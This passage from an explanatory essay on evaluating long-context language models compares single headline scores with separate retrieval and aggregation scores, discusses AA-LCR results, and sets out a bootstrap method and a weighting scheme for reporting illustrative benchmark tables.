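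The abilities clearly overlap, and none of these studies shows that two is the right number. But the abilities don't have to be independent to be worth reporting separately. Over that range, all nine models gained at least 26 points on SSL tasks, while none gained more than two points on ASL tasks and seven lost points. An average of the two scores wouldn't show which ability had changed.

### The case for one score

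A single score is easy to compare, and real work often mixes both abilities. AA-LCR, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), mixes them in 100 questions, each about a set of documents averaging roughly 100,000 tokens. A typical question requires comparing financial figures from several company reports, so the model has to find the figures, combine them and draw a conclusion. Splitting the question into those steps would remove the mixture the benchmark is meant to test.

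Human testers got 40% to 60% of the questions right on their first attempt, and at least one tester answered every question correctly. In August 2025 the highest-scoring models were o3 with 69%, Grok 4 with 68% and a version of Qwen3 with 67%.

With 100 questions, the standard error of those scores is almost five points, so the order of the top three means little. The score also doesn't show whether a model missed a question because it overlooked a report or because it miscalculated a percentage. The models' total output on the test ranged from 22,000 to 2.7 million tokens.

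The AA-LCR score is also weighted, though less obviously than an average of two groups. Of its 100 questions, 63 use company documents and six use legal documents, so a law firm that chooses a model by this score is relying mostly on financial questions.

A score on such a test shouldn't count as evidence of whole-prompt reasoning. On AA-LCR, agents that read only selected passages did at least as well as models that received all the documents. Artificial Analysis expects AA-LCR scores to track how well models understand large codebases and long conversations, which is plausible where a task needs a few facts from different places.

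A single score is enough for shortlisting models, since strong models tend to do well on both retrieval and whole-prompt reasoning. Deciding how long a prompt a model can handle, or which part of a system to fix, requires separate scores.

### What to put in the report

The main table for a benchmark built on the customer messages could look like this. The scores are made up, and each row has 400 test questions per length, with a separate prompt for every question.

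| | No messages | 4,000 tokens (baseline) | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lookup: what did customer 37 order?** | | | | | |
| Attempted (%) | – | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Correct when attempted (%) | – | 98 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Correct overall (%) | 0 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 92 |
| 95% interval | – | 96–99 | 95–98 | 92–97 | 89–94 |
| **Aggregation: which complaint is most common?** | | | | | |
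| Attempted (%) | – | 100 | 99 | 90 | 70 |
| Correct when attempted (%) | – | 92 | 85 | 70 | 60 |
| Correct overall (%) | 10 | 92 | 84 | 63 | 42 |
| 95% interval | – | 89–94 | 80–87 | 58–68 | 37–47 |

The model is good at both tasks in short prompts, so a lack of baseline ability doesn't explain its low aggregation score at 128,000 tokens. It answered only 70% of those questions, and the other 30% are not counting errors, just as GPT-5.2's refusals on OOLONG are not. But its accuracy on attempted questions also fell from 92% to 60%, so missing answers don't explain the whole decline. With a pass mark of 80%, the model's prompt-length limit is at least 128,000 tokens for lookup and between 16,000 and 64,000 for aggregation.

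Similar-example tests, tracking tasks and lookups that require counting should have their own blocks in the same format. The output limit, reasoning setting and any tools can go in a note to the table.

The intervals in the table describe one score at a time. To test whether performance changed between two lengths, the designer should again compare results question by question. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, do this for agents with different limits on context. The procedure also works for prompt lengths:

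1. For each question, subtract the score at the shorter length from the score at the longer one.
2. Draw a random sample of these differences, as large as the original set, putting each one back after drawing it.
3. Record the sample's average, and repeat several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

As with OOLONG, questions that share a prompt have to be drawn together. For aggregation, the longer prompt contains more complaints, so the same question may have a different answer at each length. The designer can still pair the two versions by building the longer prompt from the shorter one and keeping the top complaint's lead at the same percentage.

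Repeated runs are also necessary. Li and colleagues found that agents often switched between right and wrong answers to the same question as the limit changed, partly because their behaviour varies from run to run. They report the average and standard deviation of three runs for their main results.

If the benchmark needs a headline score, the designer should choose the weights before testing any models and print them next to the score. With equal weights, the model in the table scores 95% at 4,000 tokens and 67% at 128,000. A support team that expects nine lookups for every aggregation question would weight lookups at 90% and aggregation at 10%, which gives 97% and 87%. If changing the weights reverses the ranking of two models, the report should give the weight at which they switch, such as two thirds for Mistral Nemo and Phi-3-Medium.
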